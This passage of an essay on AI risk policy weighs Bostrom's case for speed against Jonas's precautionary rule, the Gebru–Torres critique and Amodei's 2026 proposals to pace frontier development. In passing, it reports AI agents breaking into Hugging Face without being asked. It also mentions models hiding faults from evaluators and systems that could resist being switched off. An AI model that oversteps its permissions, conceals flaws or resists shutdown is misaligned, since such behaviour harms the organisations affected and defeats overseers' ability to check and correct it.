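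In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The paper does recommend a pause in many cases, and Bostrom says it doesn't by itself imply any policy. In a note to the version he posted online, he explains that he set aside the calculation that includes future generations. But executives who want to go fast could easily quote the 97 percent figure and leave out the note. An earlier analysis, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few percent might be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

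### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could affect the whole future of humanity, people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He reasoned that evolution can tolerate mistakes because its changes are small, while technology makes large changes quickly and becomes harder to correct as it gathers momentum. He also argued on moral grounds that a person may gamble with her own life, and a leader may risk a great deal to save a nation from destruction, but nobody may stake the existence of humanity on an improvement that people could live without.

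Bostrom replies that the forecast is bad either way, since everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. Jonas could answer that humanity survives when people die one by one and leave children behind. The comparison with surgery leaves out this difference. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only his own life, whereas a failed superintelligence would also kill everyone who had objected to building it.

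Jonas's rule can't give priority to every frightening forecast, however unlikely. To be workable, it has to let people dismiss a fear when a good calculation rules it out. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Nobody has a calculation of that quality for superintelligence, so Jonas's caution has more force here than it would for most new technologies.

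### Tiny chances of vast value

Numbers like 10<sup>52</sup> can be used to justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to create 10<sup>52</sup> happy lives by magic in return. If she thinks his story has one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of being true, then by her estimate handing over the wallet would create a trillion lives on average. Bostrom published a version of this puzzle, known as Pascal's mugging, in 2009. He uses similar arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, though with a far larger probability, to argue that even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years could be worth an astronomical amount to people now alive.

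The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that ignoring very small probabilities, the natural response, has strange results too. Suppose a patient is certain to live one more year, and a doctor offers her a 99.9 percent chance of ten years instead. She accepts, and he keeps offering to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a thousandth of her remaining chance. Each trade looks good, yet after 10,000 of them her chance of living at all is about one in 22,000. To avoid this, she has to refuse some trade that looks just as good as the one before.

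The case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive means about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Tiny probabilities are a bigger problem for claims about what one donor or researcher should do, since that person might change the risk by only a billionth.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the race

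The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think this way of reasoning helped start the race. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they group transhumanism with six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace the movements' hopes for perfected minds to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the promise of utopia leads people to overlook harm AI companies are already doing, such as exploiting low-paid workers who label data.

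An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. The group also includes Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban the technology, so membership doesn't determine a person's view of the race. Profit could explain much of the race without ideology. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) points out how much money depends on staying ahead while OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares.

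Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can say what a complete test would involve. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with a defined job. A company could reply that it can still test a general system on the tasks its customers give it, but those tests could miss actions that nobody asked for, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

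### What developers now say about speed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei warned that humanity might not be mature enough for the power it was about to receive. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Even so, he thought that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep developing it.

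By September, Amodei wanted to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) are the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Today's models are good enough to learn from, and he believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late.

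Amodei doesn't say how much a delay would lower the risk. By the simple rule, a two-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by at least about 1.5 percentage points. Halving a 10 percent risk would cut it by 5 points, more than three times the reduction needed, even if only people now alive count.

Dario Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, too, promised to let evaluators in, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

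On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on self-improvement and the general pace of progress. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November and sold shares to the public for the first time that month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

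If each 14-day wait delayed the end of all deaths by 14 days, about 2.4 million people would die in that time. That is 0.03 percent of everyone alive, so by the simple rule the wait is justified if it cuts the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. Two weeks might be long enough to catch something as obvious as the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI noticed about six days after it ended, but it seems far too short to find a fault that a model is hiding.

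Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI can be built safely. He also says the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

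Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is big enough to allow more caution, and asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everybody. His answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to one that others don't join.

A pause could also make things worse. Bostrom warns that research might move to secret military projects, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Enforcing a pause might require a dangerous amount of surveillance, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but most apply much less to a short wait before a company uses its newest model to build the next one.

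### Using narrower AI for particular problems

People could also pursue cures without building superintelligence. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists look for drugs. It can't plan a cyberattack or resist being switched off. Researchers could build similar tools for designing batteries or finding tumours in scans, and test each one on the task it was built for.

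If such tools saved lives, delaying superintelligence would also do less harm. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait fifty years while safety research continued, at about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. In the simple case, with narrower tools cutting the yearly death rate from 0.75 to 0.5 percent, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from superintelligence by more than about 0.5 percentage points.

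Bostrom doubts that medicine will improve so quickly before superintelligence arrives, because treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. Using only narrow tools would also lose much of the speed in Amodei's forecast for biology, which relies on general systems that choose the experiments and direct the staff. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, as a program that only designs viruses would be.

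Companies have a strong commercial reason to build general systems, since one model can serve lawyers, programmers and chemists. But society could do medical research with the general models it already has, without building stronger ones. Anthropic's search for new enzymes, for instance, used many copies of an existing model.

To somebody who counts all future people, even a century of this would be a small loss, as long as it did not become permanent and no other disaster struck. The people who would lose most are those already ill with something the narrower tools can't cure in time.
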